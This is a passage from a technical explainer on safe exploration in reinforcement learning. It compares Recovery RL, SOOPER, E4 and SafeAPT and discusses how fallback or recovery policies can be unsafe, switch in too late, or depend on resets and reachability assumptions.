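where $\delta$ limits how far the policy may change in one update and $m$ is the largest change in expected danger in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $m = 0.001$, this term is 1.4, which is already more than any probability can be. The critic's overestimation can offset it in the formula, but only if the overestimation is large enough.

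With Recovery RL, an algorithm by Thananjeyan and colleagues, some of the failures happen before the agent starts its task. The agent first learns from recordings that include constraint violations, which people can produce deliberately under supervision. For example, a person might steer a robot gently into a wall a few times to show it what a collision looks like. The agent uses the recordings to train an estimate of danger and a recovery policy, and it continues to train both during the task.

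When the recovery policy overrides a dangerous action, the task policy could fail to learn from the override and keep proposing the same action. Thananjeyan and colleagues prevent this by recording the result as if the proposed action had caused it. If the task policy proposes driving at a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the task policy learns that driving at the wall moves the robot backwards. SOOPER addresses the same problem by ending the simulated run.

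Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles, it was three times as high. This ratio does not show how many violations occurred. An algorithm with 90 successes and 30 violations has the same ratio as one with three successes and one violation, but it does far more damage.

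### When the fallback is unsafe or comes too late

Every method here that aims to avoid all violations needs something safe before learning in the real environment starts. SOOPER uses its fallback, and E4 uses a set of known states where the agent can wait at low constraint cost. SafeAPT needs at least one policy that passes its safety test. If none does, every policy scores zero and the selection rule gives no basis for choosing between them, so the designers would have to add an instruction to stop.

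*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that engineers on real projects often avoid the dangers of exploration by hard-coding the agent to stay away from catastrophic behaviour. It adds that this may become harder as agents grow more autonomous and work in more complex settings, because nobody can anticipate every possible catastrophe. Even a rule as simple as "stop", which works well for a robot in a corridor, can be dangerous for one on a level crossing.

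If SOOPER's fallback exceeds the budget, the algorithm has no other protection. With an accurate model, it will detect the danger and reject the learning policy's actions from the first step, but it then switches to the same unsafe fallback. The designers could test the fallback on its own first, but the $3/n$ rule would require hundreds of real episodes even for a budget of 0.01. Testing it in the simulator would avoid those episodes, but errors in the simulator are part of the reason for learning in the real world.

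A fallback can also fail in the states where it has to take over, even if it is safe from the starting state. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trained several safety policies for this role. Over three training runs, the agent made no mistakes with one of these policies and more than 25 with the worst. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, every mistake happened while the safety policy was already in control. The agent had recognised the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the networks that estimated the danger gave very different estimates just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had trained very little on such states.

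SOOPER's uncertainty penalty should help here because it covers the whole path the fallback is expected to follow, so unfamiliar states further along that path trigger an earlier handover. This works only if the networks disagree about those states. The researchers who found the late handovers propose instead to keep training the safety policy while the agent explores.

E4's guarantee also requires the expected number of steps between any two states, under the best policy for the journey, to be small enough for the agent to return within its budget. This is a stricter form of the assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel criticised, that an agent can always get from any state to any other. A robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs, for example, may have no way back. The agent must also know enough about unfamiliar places to plan its return. If it knows nothing about them, the uncertainty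 set includes the possibility that every action leads further away, and no escape plan is safe. In one example, Bossens and Bishop supply this knowledge by assuming that an expert has described how the agent moves and how walls stop it.

SOOPER requires only that the fallback can continue at an acceptable cost, not that the agent can return to where it came from. But its episodes end with a reset, so on a real race track someone or something has to put the car back at the start. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* leaves learning without resets as an open problem.
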